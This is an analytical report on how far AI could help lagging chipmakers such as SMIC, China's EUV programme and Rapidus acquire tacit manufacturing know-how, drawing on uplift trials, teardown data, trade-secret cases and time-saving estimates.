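
Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found similar evidence in a real workplace, where they studied an AI assistant that advised technical-support staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that staff with the assistant solved more problems per hour, and that the less skilled and less experienced gained most. The 2025 evidence was consistent with the software passing on the habits of the better workers. However, the Alibaba experiment found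 that AI can improve how staff deal with customers without improving how often they solve the problem, which resembles the tutoring result.

A country with many inexperienced engineers would not necessarily gain the most from such tools. In customer support, the good habits that the tools passed on seem to have come from more capable workers doing the same job. Software trained on a Chinese fab's own records could usefully bring its weaker engineers up to the level of its stronger ones, but it would still lack the know-how that separates the fab's best engineers from TSMC's.

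### Trials of hands-on work

Some know-how consists of manual skill and trained perception, and biologists have tested whether AI can teach it, using more careful trials than anyone in chipmaking has. The earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and the rest used the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants learned to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA and carry out other steps that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written procedure, and they chose their materials from an inventory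 that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group succeeded at growing cells 69 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the other group, and did so about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to pick up by watching.

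The models had done much better in written and computer-based tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked only at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The obvious explanation for the difference is that novices got good advice but lacked the manual skill to follow it.

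That explanation is at best half right. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before the bench work, participants had to work out at a computer which pieces of DNA to join. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having chosen correctly. Twelve of them succeeded, so nearly four in five appeared to have failed at the bench. But many had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

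Bad advice therefore explains much of what looked like a lack of manual skill. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41 per cent probably overstates the success rate for everyone. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and that they handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial today could well show a larger effect.

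More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The group had unlimited attempts and could see within days whether the cells were alive. Novices seem able to work out a good deal of unwritten skill on their own when it is easy to try again, which it usually is not in a chip factory.

The nearest equivalent in chipmaking comes from a university cleanroom. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, recorded experts at Harvard on video from the expert's viewpoint, sometimes along with their hand and eye movements. Software matched the recordings to each step of the written procedure. Novices then wore a headset that showed them the next step, tracked their actions and corrected their mistakes. With only the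 manual, novices often failed to finish an etch or to coat a wafer evenly. With the headset, they etched as productively as a typical experienced user, and their first coatings were within the target thickness range.

The system also caught mistakes by experienced people, including one who had set an etcher to 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30. Its average accuracy across four kinds of etching error was 96 per cent. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes similar goggles called LabOS, from a team at Stanford and Princeton.

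These results are encouraging, but the comparison favors the headset because the other novices had only a manual, while a real trainee can ask colleagues. Five of the 13 researchers also work for a company, UltraReality Technology. The headset taught novices to run one machine correctly, a job that production fabs mostly leave to robots and stored recipes. It would be more useful in maintenance, where technicians still work by hand, but a chipmaker trying to catch up would first need to record an expert doing the job well, perhaps someone hired from a rival.

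Some experts would also hesitate to rely on such a system. When scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) explained their reluctance to use AI in physical work, they most often cited the consequences of an error. One operates on rats, and a single wrong answer could waste ten hours of surgery and months of training the animal. A technician who has taken apart an expensive etcher would probably hesitate for the same reason.

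### Finding it again by experiment

A follower that cannot observe the experts can try to work out what they know, and the Harvard system helped with that too. For a rubbery plastic called SEBS, it needed two measurements to find the spin speed and concentration that gave a film of the required thickness, while testing the whole range of settings took 12. An expert would not have tested the whole range, so the reduction compared with a skilled person is less than sixfold.

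The work on brain probes is more interesting because the researchers had no recipe to copy. Lin and colleagues wanted to seal metal wiring between two thin layers of SEBS, a material that ordinary chipmaking methods damage. The software predicted that coating the second layer directly would dissolve the first, and suggested making it separately and floating it into place. The loose film was hard to handle, so the software proposed carrying it on a piece of silicone rubber, which worked. The software did the job of an experienced colleague who notices a problem and remembers a trick from elsewhere. But the researchers were working on a device a few micrometres thick and could see each failure as it happened, which engineers at an advanced node seldom can.

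Slow feedback makes it more important to design good experiments, and AI is still fairly weak at this. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could plan their own experiments in simulated laboratories built largely from real data. The best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. The most common experimental error by Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was accepting an explanation without running a test that could have ruled out the alternatives.

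That habit would slow yield learning. Suppose chips near the edge of the wafer keep failing, and either an etcher or a polisher could be responsible. An experienced engineer would send half the next batch through a different etcher and keep everything else the same. If the software instead blames the etcher because that explanation sounds right, the fab may spend weeks adjusting a machine that works properly. This weakness may not last, since models have improved quickly at other kinds of reasoning, and a fab can require split batches whatever the software recommends. For now, a chipmaker trying to catch up would still need engineers who can tell when an explanation needs testing.

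### Language models trained on semiconductors

Companies have also tried to put chip knowledge directly into language models. SemiKong, a 2024 adaptation of Meta's Llama 3 to chip manufacturing, was an early example. *Micius-Flash* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more capable successor with 27 billion parameters, released openly in November 2026. The model is small enough for a chipmaker to run on its own computers, so the company would not have to send process data to an AI firm.

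The team built a tree of semiconductor topics from standards and reference works, and software agents extended it by searching documents. The team then generated questions from each branch, along with programming tasks based on public code and manuals. To remove errors, they put each knowledge question to several strong models and kept it only if the models' answers agreed with the reference answer and the source. This is a sensible quality check, but it also removes any question whose answer strong models neither know nor can work out, so the remaining questions are very unlikely to test unwritten know-how.

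The team tested the model mostly on writing hardware code and reading circuit diagrams, which are design skills. The model's results were modest on SemiBench, the team's own test of semiconductor knowledge.

| Model | SemiBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, a general model of the same size | 42.5 |
| Micius-Flash | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general OpenAI model | 88.0 |

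Specialised training added about seven points, while the strongest general model was almost 40 points ahead. If broad reading helps this much on a test of chip knowledge, the answers are probably in print. A follower, like everyone else, can get most of that knowledge from any good general model.

Tests aimed at manufacturing have the same limit. *FAB-Bench* (2026) draws its questions from more than 150 conference papers, more than 70 patents and standards from the industry association SEMI. It describes the patents as containing proprietary details, and some do, but patents are public. A model with a perfect score would have mastered written knowledge, which is the lowest barrier to entry.

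Banad and Sharif note that language models can draft a fluent sequence of manufacturing steps that exposes the wafer to more heat than it can take or sends it through machines that would contaminate it. Avoiding some of these errors takes only textbook physics, but avoiding others requires knowing which machines a particular fab has and what has gone through them, information that only the fab's own staff and records can supply.

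### Which kinds of know-how are within reach

How well AI can capture tacit knowledge depends on which of Collins's three kinds it is. Bodily skill now looks more teachable, given the headset results and the novices who grew cells with the help of videos.

It is harder to judge whether AI can capture collective knowledge. Knowing how to correct a child without discouraging her is a social skill, which Collins would expect people to acquire by living among others, but it was the part of tutoring that GPT-4o passed on best. GPT-4o had the advantage of training on an enormous amount of writing by people who share the same culture. Only a few thousand people know which alarms justify stopping production at a particular fab, and no book records it. A model given years of the fab's shift reports and messages might pick up some of that knowledge. Only the chipmaker could run that experiment, and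 it would have little reason to publish the result.

Relational knowledge, which people could write down but have not, is the most promising kind for AI to capture. Leading chipmakers have been collecting it for years without waiting for AI.

### TSMC's register of trade secrets

TSMC set up a system in 2013 for employees to register trade secrets. By 2026 it held 670,000 entries, or roughly 50,000 a year, according to TSMC (2026). The company gives an award to the most valuable entries, about one in 170 so far. In April 2026, 22 companies with registration systems of their own attended a TSMC workshop on trade secret registration.

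TSMC has added AI to the register in two stages. In 2023 it built a model to find employees who had submitted promising entries but never won the award, and paired them with past winners for individual mentoring. By 2025, 120 people had taken part and 22 had won. In 2026 it introduced its own language model, which can search the register and has learned from the winning entries. The model picks out the main technical features of an entry, compares it with others, ranks it, and suggests improvements that its author may not have considered. A committee uses the ranking to help choose the winners.

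Much of what TSMC's engineers know is therefore already in writing, but the register probably has gaps. Engineers have more reason to register ideas that might win a prize than dull habits, such as waiting an hour after a cleaning before trusting a chamber. They also cannot register what they do not realise matters, like the transformer in Collins's laser story. The mentoring scheme also suggests that written entries are not enough, because TSMC had hundreds of thousands of them and still used the software only to choose the pairs, leaving the teaching to people.

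Within TSMC, the register and the model should make know-how easier to reuse. An engineer in Arizona could search for how a team in Taiwan solved a similar fault, without knowing whom to ask. TSMC has not said how much time this saves in process development. Rivals do not benefit unless the material leaks.

A leak would now do more damage. A rival that hires one engineer gets a small part of TSMC's know-how, but the register gathers much of it in one place, and a model trained on the register might fit on a portable drive. AI also makes stolen documents more useful. A thief with 10,000 entries used to need experts to interpret them, but can now ask a language model which ones are relevant to a particular defect and what assumptions they depend on. Prosecutors in Taiwan have already brought cases over stolen TSMC process data.

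Nenni (2026), in *TSMC Pioneers a New Era in AI-Powered Trade Secret Management*, argues that AI will also help with defence by scanning company documents for sensitive material and flagging unusual downloads. He presents this monitoring as part of TSMC's programme, but TSMC's own description covers only ranking and improving entries. Any large chipmaker could plausibly use it, and it would catch an employee who copies thousands of files more easily than one who photographs a screen once a week.

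The register probably helps TSMC more than it endangers it. TSMC uses it every day and constantly adds to it, whereas a thief would get a copy that starts going out of date immediately and describes TSMC's machines rather than the thief's own. The value of a stolen copy would depend on what the thief can build. A Chinese fab with only DUV machines could directly apply many of the entries about TSMC's first 7 nm process, but most entries about the critical layers at 3 nm would be written for EUV scanners.

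## What has held back countries trying to catch up

Engineers who changed jobs carried know-how between chipmakers long before AI could help. How much a company gained from them depended on the machines and experience it already had. Current attempts to catch up lack different things. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, has money and capable engineers but cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A secret Chinese state project is trying to build one. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, can buy the machines it needs and learned its process from IBM, but it has never made chips in volume.

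### An engineer who changed employers

Liang Mong Song spent nearly 20 years at TSMC and helped develop its FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin. AppleInsider reports that he left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for a promotion to head all its research and development. He later became chief technology officer of a chip division at Samsung.

TSMC took Liang to court. According to CDRinfo, Taiwan's Supreme Court relied on outside experts who had compared key parts of TSMC's and Samsung's processes. Samsung's 45, 32 and 28 nm generations had grown increasingly like TSMC's, and seven areas of the process were nearly identical. One was the shape of a silicon-germanium alloy inside Samsung's 28 nm transistors, which was a diamond, as at TSMC. IBM, which had been developing processes with Samsung, used a U shape. In August 2015 the court barred Liang from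 working for Samsung until the end of that year. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a note by a Taiwanese law firm, adds that he was forbidden to reveal information about TSMC's research staff, which Samsung could have used to recruit them.

The ban came too late to protect TSMC's lead. Its chairman, Morris Chang, had already conceded in January 2015 that Samsung would be ahead in FinFETs that year, and a Taiwanese magazine gave Liang much of the credit.

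The matching shapes are weaker evidence than they seem, because anybody with an electron microscope can see a diamond-shaped crystal in a finished TSMC chip and decide to copy it. Getting such a crystal to grow properly on every transistor is harder, and an engineer who had overseen that work could save a team many failed attempts. Samsung was also well placed to use his knowledge, because it bought machines from the same suppliers as TSMC and already had thousands of engineers who could carry out his suggestions.

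In 2017 Liang moved again, this time to SMIC. Lien and Shen reported in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* that SMIC expected him to help it begin producing FinFETs. LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC* describes a suit that TSMC filed in 2006, accusing SMIC of copying stolen documents down to the typing errors. The companies settled in 2009. If the accusation was true, SMIC had held a good deal of TSMC's written knowledge for over a decade and still needed help making FinFETs, which its rivals were selling by 2015.

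Less than five years after Liang arrived, SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips. His contribution can't be separated from those of his colleagues, the state's money and the DUV machines SMIC had imported. But the order of events fits what Collins found among laser builders, who got little from documents until they had dealt with someone who had built a working laser.

### SMIC's 7 nm family

SMIC's 7 nm processes are called N+1, N+2 and N+3. The company was shipping N+1 chips by mid-2022. N+2 appeared in late 2023 in the Kirin 9000s, a phone processor designed by the Chinese electronics group Huawei. N+3 followed in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030.

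TechInsights took apart and measured Huawei's Kirin 9030 and identified its process as a scaled version of SMIC's earlier 7 nm technology, with transistors packed much less tightly than in TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Huawei had been one of TSMC's first 5 nm customers until American controls ended the arrangement in late 2020. Five years later, its best phone processor was made on a less dense process than the TSMC one it had used in 2020.

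SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's research firm, published its own teardown six months later. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compared the Kirin with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process that uses some EUV.

| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
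| Height of a standard circuit cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest metal layer | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Patterning of that layer | Quadruple | Double |

Pitch is twice the half-pitch, so a DUV scanner cannot print a pitch below about 72 nm in a single exposure, and about 80 nm is more usual. To go finer, a fab prints a coarse set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for every printed line, which reduces an 80 nm pitch to 40 nm. Repeating the process gives four walls per line, so a 130 nm pitch becomes 32.5 nm. Any error in the thickness of either film changes the spacing of the final lines. On the Kirin, neighbouring wires vary between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width.

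The 32.5 nm figure is smaller than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop chips, made on 18A. Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison true but cherry-picked. The layer only joins transistors within a small cell, and Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, so it has less need to pack the front wiring tightly. Overall, N+3 has 38 per cent fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of 18A.

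SMIC's engineers matched the density of TSMC's N6 process partly by making the cell shorter. They did this by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, which TSMC does not do at N6. SMIC's fins are also taller and narrower, at about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times at N6. Tall, thin fins are hard to etch without bending or breaking them, so SMIC's engineers do not seem to be far behind in etching, at least, though the fin measurements come from only a handful of slices.

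The finished chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, performs only about as well as leading Android phones did three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more work on one watt, making the Apple core more than five times as energy-efficient. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to both Apple's better core designs and TSMC's much newer processes, so the comparison exaggerates the handicap that comes from SMIC's manufacturing alone.

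### Yield, cost and the supply of AI chips

A teardown shows how a chip is built but not what share of the chips produced actually work, and SMIC does not publish its yields. Ahmad and Wagner judge that SMIC's N+3 process does not match TSMC's N6 on maturity or cost, because it relies much more heavily on multi-patterning.

The best-known yield figure is for an earlier process. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, its most advanced for AI at the time, worked, up from about 20 per cent a year before. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions. People involved in China's chip programme also told Reuters that export restrictions had limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. China's output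 has probably grown since, but these figures are too old to show by how much.

Yield falls steeply as chips get larger, so a mediocre process can still make small phone chips successfully. The Kirin 9030 covers only about 1.4 cm², so Huawei's success in phones is weak evidence about its supply of larger AI chips.

Yield matters even more to a company that cannot buy enough scanners. The number of good chips it makes in a day is

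good chips = (exposures per day / exposures per wafer) × chips per wafer × yield

Suppose a fab's scanners can manage 10,000 exposures a day and each wafer needs 100, so the fab finishes 100 wafers. With 65 large chips on each wafer and a 40 per cent yield, it makes 2,600 good chips a day. Raising the yield to 60 per cent gives 3,900, the same output as the fab would get from 50 per cent more scanners at the old yield. These figures are invented, but real fabs also get more good chips from the same scanners when yield rises. For SMIC, know-how partly makes up for missing machines, so the barriers are harder to separate than a list suggests.

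Still, the lack of EUV machines seems to be the main cause of SMIC's delay. Its engineers have matched the density of N6 by a harder route than TSMC took, which would be surprising if they mainly lacked skill. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's N5, which went into volume production in 2020. Without EUV, SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning on more layers to get there, and Ahmad and Wagner expect the move to take longer than the last one and leave less room for error.

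A shortage of capital has not held SMIC back in the same way. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and remains the world's largest buyer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). There is no public evidence that AI helped develop any of the three generations.

The Chinese government is now transferring SMIC's know-how to another Chinese chipmaker. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group on government orders. They name Alibaba's chip arm and Cambricon, an AI chip designer, as companies that could benefit. SMIC has little commercial reason to help a competitor well, so Hua Hong's yields should give some idea of how much know-how a government order can transfer. If they come close to SMIC's within a year or two, SMIC's lead over other Chinese chipmakers was never well protected.

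### Home-made DUV machines

Every advanced chip that China makes still depends on ASML's DUV scanners, although Chinese suppliers have done well with other machines. According to industry figures cited by Tom's Hardware, domestic equipment made up 35 per cent of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The share passed 40 per cent in etching and deposition but was only 18 per cent in lithography, where the domestic machines were mostly for older chips and packaging.

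That may be changing. Reuters reported in July 2026 that a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, had begun producing immersion scanners, the most capable kind of DUV machine (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*). The Information, a technology news outlet, had earlier reported planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The 2027 target is about 15 per cent of the roughly 130 such machines that ASML delivers each year.

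Aishengna took in engineering teams from two older Chinese lithography companies. SMIC had begun testing a prototype from one of them the year before, and the Financial Times likened that prototype to an ASML model from 2008. The first of the new machines will go to fabs for testing. Nobody has published how many wafers the machines process per hour or how accurately they align one pattern with the next. ASML's best immersion scanners align patterns to within 2.5 nm.

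Alignment is the more serious unknown. A fab that makes 28 nm chips prints most layers once and can tolerate a fairly poor scanner. A fab that builds a 7 nm layer from several passes needs a better one, because each misplaced pass narrows a gap only a few nanometres wide. The new machines could therefore take over older products and free up ASML scanners well before they could print SMIC's finest layers.

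The machines also still use important Japanese parts, and Tom's Hardware reports that delays in local supply limited 2026 output to about five machines. In March 2026, SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of three other Chinese companies called China's toolmaking industry "small, fragmented, and weak." Merging the lithography teams into one company looks like a response to that complaint.

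### The EUV prototype

A Chinese EUV machine would remove SMIC's main handicap. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

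Former ASML engineers led the work, and Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. Recruiters favoured recently retired Chinese-born engineers because they knew a lot and had fewer professional ties to hold them back. New staff received identity cards in false names. One recruit was surprised when his came with his signing bonus, and inside the facility he recognised old ASML colleagues who were also using aliases.

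Since 2019, China has offered chip experts who work abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Paying 100 engineers the higher figure would cost $70 million, much less than a single fab. ASML's legal remedies are weak. In 2019 it won $845 million in damages against a former engineer, who declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with support from the Chinese government.

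About 100 recent graduates also take apart components from DUV and EUV machines and reassemble them, earning a bonus when they succeed. A camera over each desk films the work. Reuters' sources called this work essential to China's lithography programme, but the article mentions no use of AI anywhere in the project. The recordings resemble those that Lin's team at Harvard made of experts in a cleanroom. Software could learn from the graduates' recordings how to reassemble a part, though probably not why ASML designed it that way.

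Secrecy makes it harder for engineers in a project like this to learn from each other. Huawei, which coordinates the work, keeps its teams apart, and one source said that they do not know what the others are working on. An engineer who fixes a problem in the light source will not pass on the technique to a colleague whose work she is not allowed to know about.

### From producing light to producing chips

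In ASML's machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light, and mirrors direct the light to the mask and then the wafer. The Shenzhen machine already does some of this, but several problems remain.

One obstacle is the power of the light source. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's production sources at roughly 600 watts and a source from a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology at about 100. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up separate from the Shenzhen project, showed a 15-watt source. If exposing a wafer took 15 seconds at 600 watts, it would take a minute and a half at 100 watts and ten minutes at 15. The comparison is rough because the laboratories may not all measure power at the same point in the machine.

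The efficiency of EUV light sources is another obstacle. A team led by Lin Nan, who once headed ASML's work on light sources, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into usable EUV light, while commercial machines need about 5.5 per cent. Lin's design would therefore need about 60 per cent more laser energy to produce the same light, and would have to get rid of the extra heat. The source also has to run for long periods without spattering the mirrors with tin. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that real progress would show up as improvements in power, reliability and contamination.

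The optics are probably the hardest part. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make them. Reuters' sources said that the Chinese prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because researchers could not get comparable mirrors. The prototype is therefore weakest in a part that ASML does not make itself, and that its former staff would be least likely to know how to make. This fits the idea that know-how travels with people, although polishing and measuring such mirrors also takes special equipment.

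Even with a complete EUV scanner, SMIC would only be starting to learn how to use it in production. ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, so Chinese fabs have no production experience with EUV masks and resists. TSMC and Samsung have been gaining that experience since 2019.

ASML's history is a guide to how long China's remaining work could take. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and in 2008 AMD and IBM used an ASML machine to print one layer of a working test chip. Commercial chips followed in 2019, 18 years after the prototype and 11 after the test chip. If China takes half as long as ASML to get from prototype to commercial chips, it would have them around 2034. If it makes a test chip in 2030 and then needs half of ASML's 11 years, it would have them around 2035 or 2036.

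China has advantages that could help it develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. ASML spent years not knowing whether EUV would ever be profitable, and much of the supply chain had to develop around it. China can salvage parts from old ASML machines, and Koch points out that a working commercial example now exists. But ASML could buy the world's best components, while China must make its own or buy them through intermediaries.

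Korean specialists are more sceptical. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks announcements of prototypes may be partly meant to convince the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He says China claimed to have a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of it in mass production. He also notes that a small Korean company has printed a pattern with its own EUV source, which means little for commercial production. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that Langdao Silex expects to need three to five years before its source is ready for mass production. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that a light source is only one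 part of a scanner.

A fab treats an EUV machine as equipment, but most of the difficulty in building one is know-how, which is spread across ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers. The equipment barrier therefore looks less solid than it does from SMIC's side, since hired engineers have already helped to solve part of the problem. But so far that is the part they had worked on before, and nothing suggests that the programme to build a machine is short of money.

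### Rapidus

Japan's attempt comes closest to testing whether a lack of know-how alone can hold a country back. Japan is an American ally, so the chipmaker Rapidus can buy EUV machines. The state has committed over two trillion yen, about $13 billion. Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* reports that the company has finished its fab in Chitose, Hokkaido, and installed its production machines. Rapidus licenses its 2 nm process from IBM.

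Rapidus also tried hard to acquire the unwritten knowledge. It sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024 to learn the process, and about 80 of them later returned to Chitose to set it up, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *Japan's Chip Push in Spotlight* (2026) says that IBM also supplies manufacturing expertise in Chitose and oversees the plant's core production systems. The successful laser builders did something similar on a much smaller scale.

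The pilot line started in April 2025. In July, Rapidus (2025) announced that it was making prototype transistors and had begun measuring their electrical behaviour. These are gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side. Samsung adopted this design at 3 nm and had very poor yields at first.

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had not yet made a working SRAM cell. SRAM is the fast memory inside a processor, and each cell usually uses six transistors to hold one bit. 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Rapidus needed stable SRAM by the summer to meet its schedule and is now at least several months behind. The information comes from unnamed people. Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) says that Rapidus has shown working transistors but not working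 memory cells.

SRAM is hard to make because the six transistors in a cell pull against each other and must stay balanced, so that writing can flip the bit but reading cannot. A small difference between neighbouring transistors that would not matter in ordinary logic can spoil the cell. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), another Chinese report on the same news, notes that a single advanced processor may contain hundreds of millions of cells. If a chip has 300 million and one cell in a billion fails at random, 74 per cent of chips have no bad cells. If one in 100 million fails, only 5 per cent do. Designers add spare cells to replace some of the bad ones, but a company without one reliable cell is far from either failure rate.

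Rapidus replied that details of its research are confidential and that it still aims to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). Three weeks later, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Rapidus would begin with standard chips for uses such as cars and robots and delay its high-end chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later. An executive blamed growing demands from customers, which have slowed work on the more complex of two design kits. That may well be true, though starting with easier products would also suit a company that is having trouble with its memory cells.

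A lack of know-how is the most likely cause of the SRAM delay, since Rapidus has the machines and the money for this stage. IBM's engineers in Albany could teach Rapidus the 2 nm process they had developed, but they had never had to run one in volume because IBM gave up its own fabs in 2015. Rapidus also skipped every earlier generation, and Goldberg and colleagues found that experience with one generation lowers the cost of others. Hatch and Mowery observed that some knowledge is lost when a process moves to a new site, which may also have happened here.

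Some of Rapidus's delay may come from the transistor design rather than a lack of know-how, since Samsung struggled with the same kind of transistor despite decades of practice. Rapidus also set itself an unusually tight schedule, planning to reach 2 nm within five years of its founding in 2022, so being a few months late is hardly a failure. If the delay grows, however, Rapidus could lose public support, and a lack of know-how would then have led to a shortage of capital.

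### AI at Rapidus

Of the three attempts, Rapidus is the only one known to have planned its factory around AI. Most fabs process wafers one at a time in some steps, such as lithography, and in batches in others, such as heating a hundred wafers together in a furnace. Rapidus processes wafers one at a time in every step of the front end of the line, where the transistors are made. It measures each wafer and feeds the data to AI models, which it expects will help it improve yields faster.

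By heating wafers one at a time, Rapidus is giving up some output in return for faster learning, which is a reasonable trade for a company that has little to sell yet. A batch furnace treats all its wafers alike, so comparing 25 versions of a heating step takes 25 runs, or 100 hours if a run lasts four hours. A machine that heats one wafer in ten minutes can test all 25 versions in just over four hours. The furnace is faster in volume production, because heating a hundred wafers in four hours works out at 2.4 minutes each.

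So far the arrangement has not prevented a delay, and Rapidus has published no yield figure that would show whether it learns faster than its rivals. Single-wafer processing reduces the time needed to compare one step with another, but most of the wait for a finished wafer remains. If a full pass takes three months, Rapidus had time for about six consecutive passes between April 2025 and November 2026, though overlapping batches would have allowed more.

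The AI models also had little to learn from. A model trained on data from thousands of good and bad memory cells can help engineers find what separates them, but until some cells work, it has only failures to train on. Engineers at that stage need somebody who recognises the fault, and the people most likely to do so work for TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

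## How much time AI could save, and who would gain more

The number of years AI could save a lagging chipmaker depends on what share of its work is thinking and how much the leaders also gain. The calculations below use illustrative inputs because chipmakers do not publish the real ones.

### Thinking time and wafer time

Let f be the share of catch-up time that engineers spend on thinking work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose AI makes that work s times faster and everything else takes as long as before. Then the share of the original time that remains is

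time left = (1 − f) + f / s

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster part speeds up a whole program. If s is 10 and f is 0.3, catching up takes 73 per cent of the original time, so a ten-year catch-up would take a little over seven years. If f is 0.6, it takes 46 per cent. Even if thinking took no time, 70 per cent of the original time would remain in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

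The length of a round of wafers gives a rough idea of f. In the earlier example, a full run takes 12 weeks in the fab and two of diagnosis, so f is one-seventh. For a partial run with two weeks in the fab and two of diagnosis, f is one-half. Real projects mix the two. A project with 20 partial runs and six full ones, one after another, would take 164 weeks, including 52 of diagnosis, so f would be about 0.32.

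The Samsung engineer John Coleman's guess about chip output implies a lower f. He thought doing office work ten times as fast would raise growth by 20 to 30 per cent, which corresponds to an f of roughly 0.19 to 0.26, if his guess applies to catch-up at all. Overlapping batches also lower f. Engineers diagnose one batch while the next is already in the fab, so finishing the diagnosis sooner saves less calendar time.

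For f to reach 0.6, engineers would have to learn mostly from short runs and simulations. This is more plausible for a follower than for a leader, because a follower can check many steps against the leader's finished chip. But the follower still needs full runs to find faults caused by interactions between steps.

### Fewer rounds of wafers

The formula assumes that AI leaves the number of rounds unchanged. If AI also helped engineers learn more from each round, they would need fewer rounds, and each round avoided would save both fab time and diagnosis time. The table applies both effects to the 164-week project.

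| What AI changes | Weeks | Share of original time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 164 | 100% |
| Diagnosis ten times faster | 117 | 71% |
| A fifth fewer rounds | 131 | 80% |
| Both of these | 94 | 57% |
| Half as many rounds | 82 | 50% |
| Half as many rounds and diagnosis ten times faster | 59 | 36% |

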